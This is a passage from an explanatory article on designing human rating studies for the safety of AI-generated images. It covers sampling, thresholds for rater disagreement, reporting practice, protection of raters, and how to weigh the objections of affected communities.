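2. **Choose 400 varied images.** They should include ordinary requests, suggestive poses, violence, stereotypes and local symbols, not just prompts written to provoke.
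3. **Get 25 independent ratings of each.** A hundred people from the communities the model will serve could rate 100 images each. They should see the request as well as the picture, and rate about ten images again later, so that the team can distinguish settled views from carelessness. The repeats add 1,000 labels.
4. **Separate the clear images from the split ones.** The team might call an image clear if no more than two of the 25 raters disagree with the rest. An image that 5% of people call unsafe would pass this test 87% of the time, one that 20% call unsafe about 10% of the time, and one that 40% call unsafe less than once in 2,000. The team should also check who the dissenters are, since they may be the only two people who understand a symbol.
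5. **Give the clear kinds of image to a small trained panel.** Three people can label thousands more, working independently, and pass on any image that one of them doubts or that divides them. All three will still agree by chance on 28% of the images that 40% of people call unsafe, so the team should send a random sample of the panel's unanimous labels to the larger pool.
6. **Find out why the others split.** If raters misunderstood the instructions, the team should rewrite them. If they imagined different uses, it should label the image separately for each setting. If they understood the picture and still disagree, someone with responsibility for the product has to choose a written policy or a limit on the share of people who object.
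7. **Train, then repeat part of the pilot on the new model's output.** Unsafe images will now be rarer, which may make raters stricter, so the team should mix in some of the original 400 to check for drift.

The 25 ratings and the limit of two dissenters are choices, not established standards. A children's hospital might want a stricter limit and more raters.

Whatever the team decides, it should publish enough for others to judge whose views the labels represent. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends reporting how many annotators there were, how they were selected, who could not take part, how many items each one labelled and whose answers were removed. It also suggests capping the number of labels per person so that a few people don't dominate. For unsafe images, the report should add the raters' relevant background, the exact instructions, the setting they had in mind, and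 whether they could see each other's answers. The individual ratings are also worth keeping, because a majority vote doesn't show how the raters split. Yang and colleagues' safety experiment would be much easier to interpret if their paper had included two sentences on these points.

### Cost and harm to raters

Collecting many ratings per image can be too expensive for a small laboratory. *Who and What?* (2026) supports collecting several opinions but warns that the cost shouldn't become a barrier. It suggests learning from existing datasets and spending new money on particular sets of items.

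A team can also collect fewer ratings by asking five people first and continuing to 25 only if they disagree. If 5% of people would call an image unsafe, the first five will agree 77% of the time, and no more ratings are needed. But if 40% would call it unsafe, the first five will still agree 9% of the time, and the team will miss the disagreement.

Stopping early also exposes fewer raters to disturbing images, which may matter more than saving money. Collecting 25 ratings of a mutilated body means showing it to 25 people. Spreading the work keeps each person from seeing hundreds of such pictures, but it exposes more people. Raters should be able to refuse a category or stop without losing pay, and blurred previews help them decide. Refusals probably make the pool look more tolerant than the public, as in the Tennessee film study, so the team should at least report how many people refused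 each category. For obvious gore, where nearly everyone's answer is predictable, the team can skip the pilot and use a filter.

### Whose objections should count?

Some images should not be left to a panel's judgment. A sexual image of a real child would be illegal even if all 25 raters thought it was harmless, and a team shouldn't show it to raters at all. The same goes for intimate pictures of adults who did not consent. A company's policy can be stricter than the law but not looser. Most of the pictures that divide raters are legal, though, so the law rarely resolves their disagreements.

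A team that wants a community's view has to decide who can give it. Advocacy groups know the recurring harms but may not represent everyone they speak for, and a single hired member represents even fewer people. Asking several members separately and recording where they disagree is better than asking one person for "the community's view". Community members should also help write the rules, because people who only vote on finished pictures can't add a harm the team never thought of.

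A majority can still overrule the people a picture harms, as in the jury example. One remedy is to let a group's own guidelines determine how the model portrays that group. People with dwarfism could then stop the model from showing them dressed as children, even if most people saw nothing wrong with it.

This rule can't extend to everything a group finds offensive. Many people in Pew's survey consider homosexuality immoral, and if their objections worked as a veto, the model could never show a same-sex couple. Under the rule, gay people would decide how same-sex couples are portrayed, because they are the ones pictured. The rule doesn't settle cases where a group disagrees about its own portrayal or where a picture of one group mocks another. The company has to decide those cases and give its reasons.
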